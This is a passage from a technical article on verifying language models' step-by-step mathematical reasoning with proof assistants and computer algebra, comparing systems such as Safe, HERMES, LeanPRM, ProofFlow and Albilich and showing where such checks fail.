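    |x + 4| * |x - 1| + |x + 4| * |x + 5| = 0 ↔ x + 4 = 0
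```

The prover succeeded. Taking out |x + 4| leaves |x − 1| + |x + 5|, which is always at least 6. The Lean statement starts from the factored form, so the writer's factoring of the two quadratics needs a separate check.

Liu and colleagues ran this process on solutions that Llama 3.1 wrote for 500 competition problems:

| | Steps | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 43,652 | 100% |
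| Translated into valid Lean | 30,809 | 70.6% |
| Proved | 25,017 | 57.3% |

The paper reports the translated share as 72.2%, but its counts give 70.6%. The prover succeeded on 81.2% of the statements it received. Its success rate was similar for algebra (81.7%) and number theory (82.1%) but lower for geometry (72.3%).

A proved statement may still misrepresent the step. GPT-4o-mini judged 80.9% of the valid statements a good match for the text, 0.4% fair and 18.6% poor. If poor matches were as common among the proved statements as among the rest, Lean proved a faithful version of only about 46% of all steps.

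#### What an unproved step predicts

Of the proved steps, 56.7% came from solutions with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved steps. These figures reflect whole solutions, and a correct step can easily be followed by a mistake.

Combined with the counts above, they imply that the prover succeeded on about 86% of translated steps in solutions with right answers and about 76% in solutions with wrong answers. A solution with a right answer and ten translated steps would therefore contain 1.4 unproved steps on average. If the failures were independent, only about one in five such solutions would have none. Rejecting every solution with an unproved step would discard most of those with right answers.

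Safe instead passes the sequence of states to a small neural network, which estimates whether the solution is right. The network never sees the text, and about 2,000 solutions were enough to train it. Safe then combines its score with that of an existing process reward model, which does read the text. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved by choosing among five solutions:

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeekMath |
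|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 49.1 | 26.1 | 76.9 | 40.8 |
| Majority vote | 50.5 | 24.8 | 78.9 | 39.3 |
| Math-Shepherd, a process reward model | 58.1 | 34.7 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Lean states only | 55.1 | 33.0 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
| Safe | 60.0 | 36.3 | 80.4 | 52.4 |
| Upper bound | 70.8 | 48.9 | 87.8 | 62.6 |

The Lean states alone did better than majority vote with three of the four models. Some of that improvement may come from solution length, because the network can also use the number of steps. Safe beat the best reward model by 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. For Llama 3.1, combining two ordinary reward models without Lean reached 59.6%, nearly the same as Safe. For DeepSeekMath, the best such combination reached 50.1%, so Lean seems to have helped with that model.

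Safe needs many model calls. With a cap of 16 proof attempts, it averaged 1.02 translation attempts and 6.97 proof attempts per step. With a cap of 8, the average number of proof attempts fell to 2.67, and the prover still succeeded on more than 80% of statements. These averages are not quite consistent. Raising the cap from 8 to 16 adds at most eight attempts for each unproved statement, and fewer than 20% of statements were unproved, so the average should rise to no more than about 4.3. Running the attempts in batches might explain the difference. Liu and colleagues estimate that Safe makes four to eight times as many model calls as a process reward model. They suggest that for a weak model such as Llama 3, sampling more solutions and scoring them cheaply may be a better use of the money.

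### Checking claims while the model is still working

HERMES, by Ospanov and colleagues, lets the solving model call the checker whenever it reaches an important claim. A translation model has up to four attempts to produce a statement that compiles and whose translation back into English matches the claim. If Lean proves the claim, HERMES stores it to use as a hypothesis in later checks. If Lean refutes it, the solving model revises its reasoning. If Lean does neither, the solving model can continue cautiously or try another approach. DeepSeek-V3.2 called the checker 5.5 times per problem on MATH500 and 10.4 times on the harder AIME problems.

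Over five runs, HERMES raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average score on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME from 49.3% to 74.7%, and on MATH500 from 96.6% to 98.2%. Safe, choosing among five solutions, averaged 46.7% on the AIME, and only 52.7% when given the translator and prover from HERMES. Most of the advantage therefore probably comes from checking steps while the model can still change course, whereas Safe can only choose among finished solutions.

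Ospanov and colleagues also removed parts of the system, using DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Stores proved steps | Has a prover model | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 93.0% | 50.0% |
| Yes | No | 93.0% | 50.0% |
| No | Yes | 97.0% | 60.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 97.4% | 66.7% |

When HERMES used Lean's built-in tactics instead of the prover model, it did no better than DeepSeek-V3.1 with no checker, which averaged 95.6% and 48.0%. Asking a model to state and submit its claims therefore did not help by itself. The benefit of storing proved steps is less certain, since the difference on the AIME is two problems.

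#### More attempts at translation

On HARDMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems from a graduate class, the number of translation attempts mattered a great deal:

| Translation attempts | 1 proof attempt | 4 proof attempts | 8 proof attempts | 16 proof attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 16.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 23.7% | 30.3% | 30.8% | 31.8% |
| 8 | 23.2% | 30.8% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

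With one translation attempt, extra proof attempts did not help, and the checker seems to have made the model worse. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 48 of the problems without checks and 64 with the usual four attempts at each stage, according to a breakdown by topic. Since 64 problems correspond to 30.3%, the unchecked score is about 23%, well above the scores in the first row. Failed calls may have used up the model's limited output or made it less confident in correct claims.

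Translation caused more than 60% of the checker's failures when the checker had one attempt, and 10% or less when it had a larger budget. With the larger budget, most of the other failures came from statements that the prover could neither prove nor refute. Checking steps during the solution used about as many reasoning tokens as solving the problem once, and between a sixth and a quarter as many as generating and scoring five solutions.

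#### The human audit

People checked a sample of the translations by hand. Ospanov and colleagues describe the sample as 100 steps, 50 that the prover had proved and 50 that it had failed to prove. But their topic tables contain 50 of each kind for each benchmark, so the total may have been 200.

| | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Translations judged faithful | 86% | 80% |
| Translated steps proved | 87% | 76% |

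The second row is called "coverage", but it leaves out claims the model never submitted and claims the translator couldn't handle. It also leaves out refutations, which are verdicts too.

Half the sample in the first row consists of failures, which are much rarer in practice. If 86% is the average over both halves, the share of faithful translations among all translated MATH500 steps could therefore be anywhere from 76% to 96%, depending on how the unfaithful ones are split between the halves. To estimate false acceptances, we would need the figure for the proved half alone.

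HERMES proved an estimated 95% of translated steps about equations and polynomials on MATH500 and 89% on the AIME, compared with about 30% and 58% for geometry. These are rough estimates from small counts, made by weighting the topic counts by the proof rates, but they agree with Ospanov and colleagues' explanation that Mathlib contains far more algebra than geometry.

One of the published translations illustrates what can still go wrong. The step observes that 24ⁿ ends in 6 when n is even, and concludes that 24 raised to some enormous even power ends in 6. The translator turned the observation into a hypothesis about every even natural number. In Lean, these include 0, and 24⁰ is 1. That makes the hypothesis false and the theorem vacuous:

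```
example (h : ∀ n : ℕ, Even n → 24^n ≡ 6 [MOD 10]) : False := by
  have h0 := h 0 (by simp)
  norm_num [Nat.ModEq] at h0
```

The conclusion happens to be true. But with this hypothesis, Lean could also have proved that the power ends in 4.

### Separating formal failures from mathematical ones

LeanPRM (October 2026), by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, starts from theorems already stated in Lean. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof in one pass. Each step pairs a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean line that should carry it out. The model gets no feedback from Lean, so it can't repair its mistakes. Lean then checks the lines in order. LeanPRM labels every step before the first failure "correct" and every step from the failure onward "incorrect".

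Taken literally, these labels would mark a lot of correct mathematics as wrong. One proof shows that if d divides n, then 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1, by setting n = dk and using the fact that x − y divides xᵏ − yᵏ, with x = 2ᵈ and y = 1. The argument is correct, but the Lean line fails because it names the library lemma in a form that the installed version of Mathlib does not accept.

Another proof must give, for every number N, a suitable n greater than N. It uses n = 1, which already fails when N = 1. Lean reports an error in both proofs, but only the second has a mathematical mistake.

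A second model therefore reads each error message and classifies the failure. It may fix pure syntax once, as long as the mathematics stays the same. It sorts the other failures into six mathematical classes, such as a false identity or a missing side condition, and four formal ones. To test the classes, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge 30 failed steps from each of six classes without seeing the labels:

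| Reason recorded for the failure | Type | Judged sound | Share of failed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite in the wrong direction | Formal | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Lemma misapplied | Formal | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Other | Formal | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Automatic tactic misused | Formal | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption | Mathematical | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound | Mathematical | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

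Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof whose first failure was formal, about 36% of the failed proofs. That left 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. But Opus also judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest mathematical classes. They attribute this mostly to correct steps that failed for formal reasons but that the second model misclassified as mathematical failures. Those two classes make up about half of the remaining failed proofs. Even if every failure in the other four mathematical classes was genuine, about a fifth of the remaining failed proofs would have their first "incorrect" label on a sound step.

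The labels on successful proofs were much more reliable than those on failed ones. In a separate audit of whole proofs, done before formal failures were removed, Opus disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

#### An error label one step too early

One published example shows how a label can end up on the wrong step. The theorem says that among any 1,985 distinct numbers with no prime factor above 25, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. There are nine primes below 25, so recording whether each appears an even or odd number of times in a number's factorization gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. The product of two numbers with the same pattern is a square.

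Step 5 is the claim that n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. The induction works as written, although the step is labeled unjustified. If n is more than 512, two of the numbers share a pattern. Setting them aside leaves n − 2 numbers, and 1 + (n − 2 − 512)/2 = (n − 512)/2.

The gap is in step 6, which counts the square roots of the products instead of the pairs. Two pairs can share a root, since 2 × 18 and 3 × 12 both equal 6². The Lean line for step 5 already identifies each pair by its root, which may be why Lean stopped at that step. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both first flagged a problem at step 6, and the benchmark marks both answers wrong.

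#### Training a verifier on the labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the labels to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, to check proofs written in prose. They trained a second copy in the same way on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
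| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The first row is the percentage of 200 held-out proofs in which the model labelled every step correctly. Four commercial models scored between 71.7% and 80.3%. These proofs come from the same process as the training data, so the other rows are better evidence that the training generalizes.

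On ProcessBench, the LeanPRM verifier barely improved on the untrained model. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the gap between it and the PRM800K version comes from different labelling rules, though they have not tested this directly. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, while LeanPRM marks the first unjustified step. During a longer training run, the number of solutions in which the verifier flagged an error too early grew from 158 to 379. The audit suggests another possible cause, since a model trained on sound steps labelled "incorrect" could also learn to flag errors too early.

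The verifier can't replace exact algebra either. The false form of Lagrange's identity discussed earlier comes from this study. Lean's `ring` rejected it and all four commercial models flagged it, but the longer-trained verifier accepted the whole proof containing it. When choosing among 16 proofs of olympiad problems, the standard verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, versus 32.4% for random choice.

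All the errors in the study were made by Claude models, so other kinds of error may be missing. The study also does not include a comparison with a verifier trained on the same proofs but labelled by a language model, which would show how much Lean contributed. The labelling process did not screen the original Lean proofs for `sorry`, so at least one unfinished proof entered the training data as correct.

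### Keeping one lemma for each written step

LeanPRM requires a Lean line with every sentence. When a model translates a whole proof freely, the translation can omit the written steps. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that x ≥ 0 whenever x⁵ + 7x³ + 5x ≥ x⁴ + x² + 8. The written proof assumes that x is negative. Then x⁵, 7x³ and 5x are negative, so the left side is negative. The terms on the right are positive, so the right side is positive, and the inequality fails.

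The Lean version passes the signs of the six terms to a single `linarith` call, which adds and compares them. It does not include the claim that the left side is negative. If the writer had claimed that the left side is below −8, which is false at x = −0.1, the same Lean proof would still compile.

ProofFlow turns each written step into a separate lemma, whose hypotheses are the earlier results that the step uses. Here the lemma for the last step has two hypotheses: if x is negative, the left side is negative, and if x is negative, the right side is positive. Each hypothesis is proved in its own lemma, so a mistake in either would show up in that lemma.

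In a test on 184 undergraduate proofs, translating the whole proof at once produced code that compiled for 57.1% of proofs, compared with 37.5% for ProofFlow. But ProofFlow scored higher, 0.545 against 0.279, on a scale from 0 to 1 that also measures faithfulness to the text. ProofFlow took about 32 minutes and 94,000 output tokens per proof, while whole-proof translation took 4 minutes and 15,000 tokens. More than 80% of ProofFlow's running time went to searching for proofs, which could run in parallel because each lemma lists its own hypotheses.

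*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) checks solutions one sentence at a time in Isabelle, another proof assistant. With Llama 3 8B, an old and small model, and up to ten retries per failed step, it fully verified 27.9% of solutions to school word problems. It verified at least one step in 49.5% of them, a partial result that checking only the whole proof would have missed.

Some sentences can't pass because they make no claim, such as "Make sure you see why this is the case." Others come in an unhelpful order. One solution multiplies a congruence modulo 50 by 7 and only afterwards explains that 7 has an inverse modulo 50, which makes the step reversible. When Hu and colleagues removed or reordered such sentences in 100 number theory solutions, the share that passed completely rose from 6% to 12%.

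StepProof also lets the user defer an unproved step, assume it and continue. This is a sensible way to handle an undecided step, provided the final result lists what the user assumed.

### What the success rates count

The published rates have different denominators:

| System | Steps counted | Success rate | Translations judged faithful | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | All steps with a valid translation | 81.2% proved | 80.9% | GPT-4o-mini |
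| HERMES, MATH500 | Translated claims that the model submitted | 87% proved | 86% | People |
| HERMES, AIME | Translated claims that the model submitted | 76% proved | 80% | People |
| ProofFlow | All parts of the proof, including definitions | 53.3% without error | 61.1% | Claude Sonnet 4 |

ProofFlow's rate looks low partly because it requires a faithful translation as well as a proof. The rates for Safe and HERMES include proofs of statements that don't match the text. The systems were also tested on different problems and with different models, so the table can't show which is best.

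The reported causes of failure also differ between systems. ProofFlow (Cabral and colleagues) attributes errors in 38.9% of steps to translation, 5.6% to the prover and 2.2% to the written proof. In HERMES, translation causes few failures when several attempts are allowed. Some of this difference comes from how translation failures are counted. HERMES counts a translation as failed only if it doesn't compile or doesn't match the original text when translated back, while ProofFlow uses a model to compare every part of the statement with the text.

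Translating long derivations into Lean takes a lot of work. *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026) notes that existing systems translate each statement separately, so the work grows in proportion to the number of statements, even when they have much in common. Steps in one derivation usually share their variables and assumptions, so some of this work could be avoided. LeanPRM needs Lean only to build its training data, so it doesn't have to translate the derivations it checks, but its verifier outputs a judgment without a proof.

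### Reading a failed proof

An unproved step is often correct. Suppose one step in 20 is wrong, no wrong step gets proved, and 14% of correct steps go unproved, which is about the rate in Safe's correct solutions. Then only about 27% of unproved steps are wrong. To find the wrong ones, we have to work out why each proof failed.

ProofFlow automates part of this. It first scores the translation and, if the score is high enough, looks for a proof. If it doesn't find one, it tries to prove the negation. It attributes the failure to the written statement if it proves the negation, and to the prover otherwise.

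The same approach works by hand. For example, the step "x is a length, so x³ + 1 ≥ x² + x" is correct because the difference between the two sides is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is nonnegative when x ≥ 0.

#### Syntax

To diagnose a failed proof, one can first compile the statement alone, with `sorry` in place of the proof. An error at this stage doesn't show whether the algebra step is correct. In one of Cabral and colleagues' examples, the only fault was `= by` instead of `:= by`. If the statement compiles but the proof doesn't, it helps to check for an unknown lemma name or a mismatched type before suspecting the step.

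#### A missing hypothesis

Next, compare the statement with the text and search for a counterexample. Suppose that the translator forgot that x is a length:

```
example (x : ℝ) : x^3 + 1 ≥ x^2 + x
```

At x = −2, the left side is −7 and the right side is 2, so this statement is false. But x is a length and can't be −2, so the counterexample doesn't refute the written step. The remedy is to add `(hx : 0 < x)` and try again. If the writer never states that x is positive, the checker should report the missing condition instead of adding it without comment.

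#### A weak prover

With the hypothesis in place, the statement is true, but `linarith` still fails on it because the inequality isn't linear. More attempts or a stronger prover may help, although in HERMES the gains from extra proof attempts were small beyond four. Splitting the step is often more effective:

```
example (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) : x^3 + 1 ≥ x^2 + x := by
  have h₁ : x^3 + 1 - (x^2 + x) = (x - 1)^2*(x + 1) := by ring
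  have h₂ : 0 ≤ (x - 1)^2*(x + 1) := by positivity
  linarith
```

If one of the smaller claims fails, we know which part of the step to examine. If we still have neither a proof nor a counterexample, the step is undecided, and the record should include the time limit and the number of attempts.

#### A false claim

Suppose that the writer had put > instead of ≥. At x = 1, both sides are 2, and 1 is a possible length:

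```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ ¬ (x^3 + 1 > x^2 + x) :=
  ⟨1, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

This refutes the step, provided the written step also uses >. Cabral and colleagues show a translation that changed ≥ to > in an inequality about the sides of a triangle. The strict version fails when all three sides have length 1, because both sides of the inequality then equal 1. Lean could refute that translation even though the written step is correct.

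Whether a step is wrong can also depend on definitions. Ospanov and colleagues describe a model that tried to prove arctan x = arccot(1/x) for negative x, and they treat this identity as an error. At x = −1, the left side is −π/4. The right side is 3π/4 if arccot takes values between 0 and π, but −π/4 if it takes values between −π/2 and π/2. Both conventions are in use, so we need to know which one the writer followed before calling the step wrong.

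## What neither kind of check can establish

One of the problems that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate Safe concerns a shirt. Its sale price is $14.40, which is 60% off the original price, and the solution concludes that it originally cost $36. With shortened names, the Lean version is

```
example (sale original : ℝ) (h₀ : sale = 14.40)
    (h₁ : sale = 0.4*original) : original = 36 := by
  rw [h₀] at h₁
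  ring_nf at h₁
  linarith
```

Lean checks the division of 14.40 by 0.4, but not that "60% off" means paying 40%, which `h₁` assumes. If the writer had read "60% off" as "60% of" and used 0.6, the same three tactics would prove that the shirt cost $24.

We can test an answer against the original word problem. A $24 shirt at 60% off sells for $9.60, and the discount is $14.40. This test catches a slip, but someone who misunderstands "60% off" will take 60% of $24, get $14.40 and be satisfied. A translation can also follow the wording more closely, with one hypothesis for the size of the discount and another for subtracting it. That makes the reading easier to inspect, but both hypotheses are still assumptions.

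Errors in writing the calculation become more common as a problem needs more interpretation. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a small model to send its calculations to an exact calculator. On new test items, the model wrote the correct calculation for 98.3% of expressions embedded in prose, 96.7% of equations and 92.8% of word problems.

Much stronger models also go wrong at the start. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) classified 94 failed proofs that GPT-5.5 wrote for undergraduate and doctoral exam problems. In 41 of them, the model had misread the problem or misjudged whether the statement was true. Another 26 failed in the middle of the reasoning, a category that includes calculation mistakes, unjustified leaps and circular arguments. An algebra checker could have caught only some of those 26.

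### Choosing the model

In physics and engineering, the equations themselves are often the doubtful part. Suppose someone throws a ball straight up at speed v₀ and wants to know how high it goes:

```
v₀ − gt = 0           the speed is zero at the top
t = v₀/g
h = v₀t               height is speed times time
h = v₀²/g
```

Suppose a derivation of the maximum height of a ball thrown straight up at speed v₀ starts from v₀ − gt = 0, solves for t = v₀/g, writes h = v₀t, and substitutes to get h = v₀²/g. SymPy confirms the solution for t and the final substitution. But h = v₀t is wrong because the ball slows down as it rises. Its average speed is v₀/2, so the height is v₀²/(2g). At 20 m/s, that is about 20 metres instead of 41. Because h = v₀t doesn't follow from the earlier lines, a checker has to treat it as a premise, and then accepts any step that follows from it.

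Similarly, SymPy can confirm that 1 + x/2, which is close to √(1 + x) for small x, is the first two terms of the series, but whether two terms are enough depends on the later steps of the derivation. If a later line contains (√(1 + x) − 1 − x/2)/x², the approximation turns it into 0, but the true value approaches −1/8 as x goes to 0, because the next term of the series is −x²/8.

A differential equation also needs boundary conditions. With no heat source, the steady temperature T along a uniform rod of length L, insulated along its sides, satisfies T″ = 0. If one end is at 100 degrees, both T = 100 and T = 100(1 − x/L) solve the equation. The first is correct if the far end is insulated, and the second if it is in ice water. Software can test either solution against either condition, but someone has to know which condition applies to the actual rod.

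### Units, limiting cases and second derivations

Dimensional analysis checks that both sides of an equation have the same kind of unit. It would reject h = v₀/g, because v₀/g has units of time, but accept h = v₀²/g, because the missing factor of 2 has no units. It also doesn't detect a speed entered in the wrong unit. If someone enters 20 m/s as 72, its value in km/h, the correct formula gives a height of 264 metres. Software that stores the unit with the number can prevent that mistake.

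Limiting cases can catch errors that dimensional analysis misses. The acceleration of a block on a frictionless slope at angle θ is g sin θ. If someone writes g cos θ, the units are right, but the formula gives an acceleration of g on level ground, where the block should stay at rest. Limiting cases would not catch g sin²θ, which is also wrong but gives the right answer both on level ground and at a vertical drop. Testing an intermediate angle would help only if we knew the answer there.

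Deriving the result by another route is usually the strongest of these checks, but it tests only the assumptions that the two derivations don't share. For the ball, setting the kinetic energy ½mv₀² equal to the potential energy mgh gives h = v₀²/(2g), which reveals the missing factor. But both derivations ignore air resistance, so their agreement can't show that it is negligible.

### Whether a theorem applies

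L'Hôpital's rule replaces the limit of a quotient with the limit of the quotient of the derivatives. In its basic form, it applies when the numerator and denominator both tend to 0. Here is a misuse of it:

```
lim (x² + 1)/(x + 1)  =  lim 2x/1  =  2        as x → 1
```

The numerator and denominator both tend to 2, so the limit is 1. A checker that tests only the calculations finds no error, because the derivative of x² + 1 is 2x, the derivative of x + 1 is 1, and 2x equals 2 at x = 1. The only mistake is the first equals sign. If the checker uses SymPy to compute the limits on both sides of that sign, it gets 1 and 2, which refutes the step. This check works only for limits SymPy can compute, and people often turn to a theorem because direct calculation has failed.

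In Lean, the outcome depends on how the translator encodes the step. One way is to let L and M stand for the two limits and to take the conclusion of the rule as a premise:

```
example (L M : ℝ) (hM : M = 2) (rule : L = M) : L = 2 := by
  linarith
```

This proof succeeds because L = 2 does follow from L = M and M = 2. Lean has checked nothing about limits.

A Lean user could fairly reply that this is a bad translation, and that Lean does check whether a theorem applies when a proof invokes the theorem itself. Mathlib's *L'Hôpital's rule for 0/0 indeterminate forms* has a version for a limit at a real number a. To use it, we have to prove that

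- f and g have derivatives f′ and g′ near a
- g′ is not zero near a
- f and g both tend to 0 at a
- f′/g′ has the limit we are claiming

For the misused limit, the third requirement includes

```
Filter.Tendsto (fun x : ℝ => x^2 + 1) (nhds 1) (nhds 0)
```

which means that x² + 1 tends to 0 as x tends to 1. This is false, so no tactic can prove it and the step fails, as it should. The protection lasts only as long as the translator leaves the requirement to be proved and doesn't add it as a hypothesis.

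A theorem's name may not be enough to determine its requirements. *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I*, a university textbook, gives the example of f(x) = x² sin(1/x), with f(0) = 0, and g(x) = x + 3x². Near 0, f/g equals x sin(1/x)/(1 + 3x), which tends to 0. But f′ is 2x sin(1/x) − cos(1/x), which keeps oscillating, so f′/g′ has no limit. L'Hôpital's rule therefore doesn't apply, and it would be wrong to conclude from the missing limit that f/g has no limit either.

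*Analysis.Section_10_5*, from the Lean companion to Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, states a different version of the rule that does cover this case. It needs derivatives only at the point itself, where f and g must both be zero and g′ must be nonzero. Here f′(0) = 0 and g′(0) = 1, so the limit is 0/1 = 0. Checking a step marked "by L'Hôpital" therefore requires knowing which version the writer used.

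Exchanging a limit and an integral can fail in the same way. The integral of (n + 1)xⁿ from 0 to 1 is 1 for every n. For each fixed x with 0 ≤ x < 1, (n + 1)xⁿ tends to 0 as n grows. Taking the limit after integrating therefore gives 1, while taking it before gives 0, even though each calculation is correct on its own. The dominated convergence theorem permits the exchange if a single function with a finite integral bounds all the functions in the sequence, but no such function exists here.

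#### Claims presented as background knowledge

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, looked for unsupported claims in eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older mid-tier model. The proofs answered three of the ten questions that Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, took from their own research. One question asks whether two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent, meaning they give probability zero to the same events. The correct answer is no. In one proof, the wrong answer follows validly from the claim that the first measure is equivalent to a simpler one. The proof calls this claim "a fundamental result". Lean could confirm the deduction if the claim were encoded as a hypothesis.

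Reading by hand, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found at least one unsupported essential claim in each of the eight proofs. They also built an automatic audit, which searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and uses a model to classify whether the sentence carries an essential claim. It flagged four proofs and missed the other four because they contained no such phrases in the relevant places. One of those applied a real theorem about an integral to a modified integral that the theorem doesn't cover. Checking the references would not have helped, since 16 of the 22 matched real papers and none was a confirmed fabrication.

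### What Albilich records

*Albilich*, a research system from July 2026, requires more evidence before a proof may use a published theorem. In the design that Gong, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *Albilich*, describe, a language model in the role of literature researcher records the theorem's exact statement, where it appears, its hypotheses, how its notation translates to the current problem, and the implication that the proof needs. Another model, the strict verifier, checks this record together with the deduction that relies on it. For the misused limit, a record along these lines would make the mistake obvious:

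```
theorem:     L'Hôpital's rule, 0/0 form
notation:    f(x) = x² + 1,  g(x) = x + 1,  a = 1
requires:    f(x) → 0 and g(x) → 0
here:        f(x) → 2 and g(x) → 2
needed for:  lim f/g = lim f′/g′
```

The verifier is still a language model reading text, so it can overlook a hypothesis that Lean would require. Albilich therefore labels accepted claims "informally verified" and reserves "formally verified" for claims with evidence from a proof assistant or similar software. Gong and colleagues leave formal verification to the next version.

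Albilich can also run computer algebra. Each record of a computation contains the mathematical question, the finite range covered, the exact code, the output and the software version. The strict verifier reads this record but doesn't rerun the code, so a claim that depends on a computation is only as trustworthy as its record. Anyone can rerun the saved code later to test the output, but that wouldn't show that the code computes what the proof needs.

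Gong and colleagues also don't accept a finite computation as proof of a general statement without a further argument. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it is 1681, which is 41². By contrast, checking n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 is enough to prove that a square never leaves remainder 2 or 3 on division by 4, because the remainder of n² depends only on the remainder of n. That dependence needs its own proof, since checking the four cases doesn't establish it.

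One of Albilich's results needs a reduction of this kind. It concerns an open problem in group theory, whether any group in a certain family has a rare symmetry property. Albilich found one that does. The proof reduces infinitely many cases to a finite list, checks the list with the computer algebra system GAP, and then argues from the list to the general case. A second run found the same group but relied on an exhaustive computation. This agreement is good evidence against a mistake in either argument. But both runs used GPT-5.6 Sol and started from the same statement of the problem, so it is weaker evidence that the runs solved the intended problem.

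### Missing cases

A step can be correct in the case it covers while the derivation leaves out another case. Kong and colleagues give the example of a model that replaced the condition |x| > M with x > M, and so forgot about large negative x. Here is a calculation where that matters:

```
x/√(x² + 1) = 1/√(1 + 1/x²) → 1
```

This is correct as x goes to infinity. For negative x the first equality fails, and the quotient tends to −1. A checker given x > M as a premise, with M positive, will pass every step.

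We can make the list of cases a claim of its own:

```
example (x M : ℝ) (h : M < |x|) : M < x ∨ x < -M := by
  rcases lt_abs.mp h with h | h
  · exact Or.inl h
  · exact Or.inr (by linarith)
```

The symbol `∨` means "or". If the derivation treats only x > M, the goal becomes `M < x`, which is false for M = 1 and x = −2. This test requires someone to notice that the derivation divides into cases, which is easy when the text says "Case 1" but much harder when the writer never thought of a second case.

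Substitution also can't show that a list of solutions is complete. The algebra software in Mohsenvand's system substitutes each rational root back into the equation. When he planted wrong roots in 200 problems, the checks rejected all of them. But an answer that listed only 1 and 2 as the roots of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 would pass substitution, although 3 is also a root.

#### Existence

A derivation can also omit a proof that the object it describes exists. This omission is easy to miss because it leaves no gap in the algebra. For example, let N be the largest positive integer. Then N² can't be larger than N, so N = 1. Each inference is valid, but there is no largest positive integer. The argument shows only that if there were one, it would be 1.

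Kong and colleagues print a model-written proof with this gap. The problem is to prove that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle is the shortest. The proof uses calculus to show that any shortest curve must be a circle, then concludes that the circle is the shortest without showing that a shortest curve exists. The conclusion is true, and the calculus is right apart from a minor sign convention, but the expert reviewer marked the last step as a fatal error.

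### True steps that don't reach the conclusion

A derivation whose steps are all correct can also prove the wrong statement or make little progress on the problem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has a category for machine-checked proofs that derive a conclusion other than the required one. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), mathematicians judged 21 attempts by an AI system at open problems they had supplied. Two attempts correctly solved easier versions of the problems, and four others had no apparent errors but made little progress. A step checker might have found no errors in any of these six.

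The number of verified steps can therefore be a misleading measure of progress. Gong and colleagues ran Albilich twice on another group theory problem, once with an "advisor" model that redirects the research when it stalls and once without. The run with the advisor verified 10 claims and solved the problem. The run without it verified 18 claims and used more computing time, but none of its chains of reasoning reached the original question before the researchers stopped it. This single comparison is weak evidence about advisors in general.

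Even steps that are all relevant may not combine into a proof. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee discuss a model's answer to a *First Proof* question. The answer shows how to smooth a surface near each of its corners, but not that the separate smoothings agree where they overlap, so it doesn't prove that the whole surface can be smoothed.

In Lean, we can fix this by stating the original claim as the final theorem and proving it from the lemmas for the individual steps. That theorem remains unproved if the proof stops early or establishes only an easier version. Unused lemmas do no harm, and we can see which lemmas the final proof uses. Albilich has a similar but informal check, in which a second verifier checks whether the accepted claims lead to the original statement or to an equivalent or stronger one.

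Models that read whole proofs can also check for these gaps, but they miss some. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier on expert annotations and accepted a proof only if the verifier approved it in all eight separate readings. On 94 test proofs, this procedure accepted 15% of the invalid ones and rejected about 21% of the valid ones.

These checks cover only the steps a model writes down, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models can increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

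### What correct calculations leave open

*Sketchpad* (October 2026) includes a theorem that states exactly what can still go wrong when every calculation is right. Its model does arithmetic on a grid in small steps, and its view at each step covers only three cells. Tables list all 2,446 views that can occur, with the correct output for each. Mohsenvand tested the model on every one, and it made no mistakes. Because each step depends only on the current view, the model's steps are correct for numbers of any length, provided the ordinary software that moves the view works as intended.

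An algebra problem needs many such calculations, and the inputs to later ones may depend on earlier results. The composition theorem assumes that each calculation returns what its table specifies for the input it received. A wrong final answer then requires at least one of three faults:

- a table specifies the wrong function
- a calculation receives the wrong input, which Mohsenvand calls a wrong transcription
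- the program that combines the results into an answer is wrong

To see why, suppose that none of these has happened. The first calculation receives the right input and returns the right result. The second depends only on the problem and that result, so it is right too, and so on to the last. The combining program then turns correct results into a correct answer. It follows that

```
P(wrong answer) ≤ P(some table is wrong)
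                + P(some transcription is wrong)
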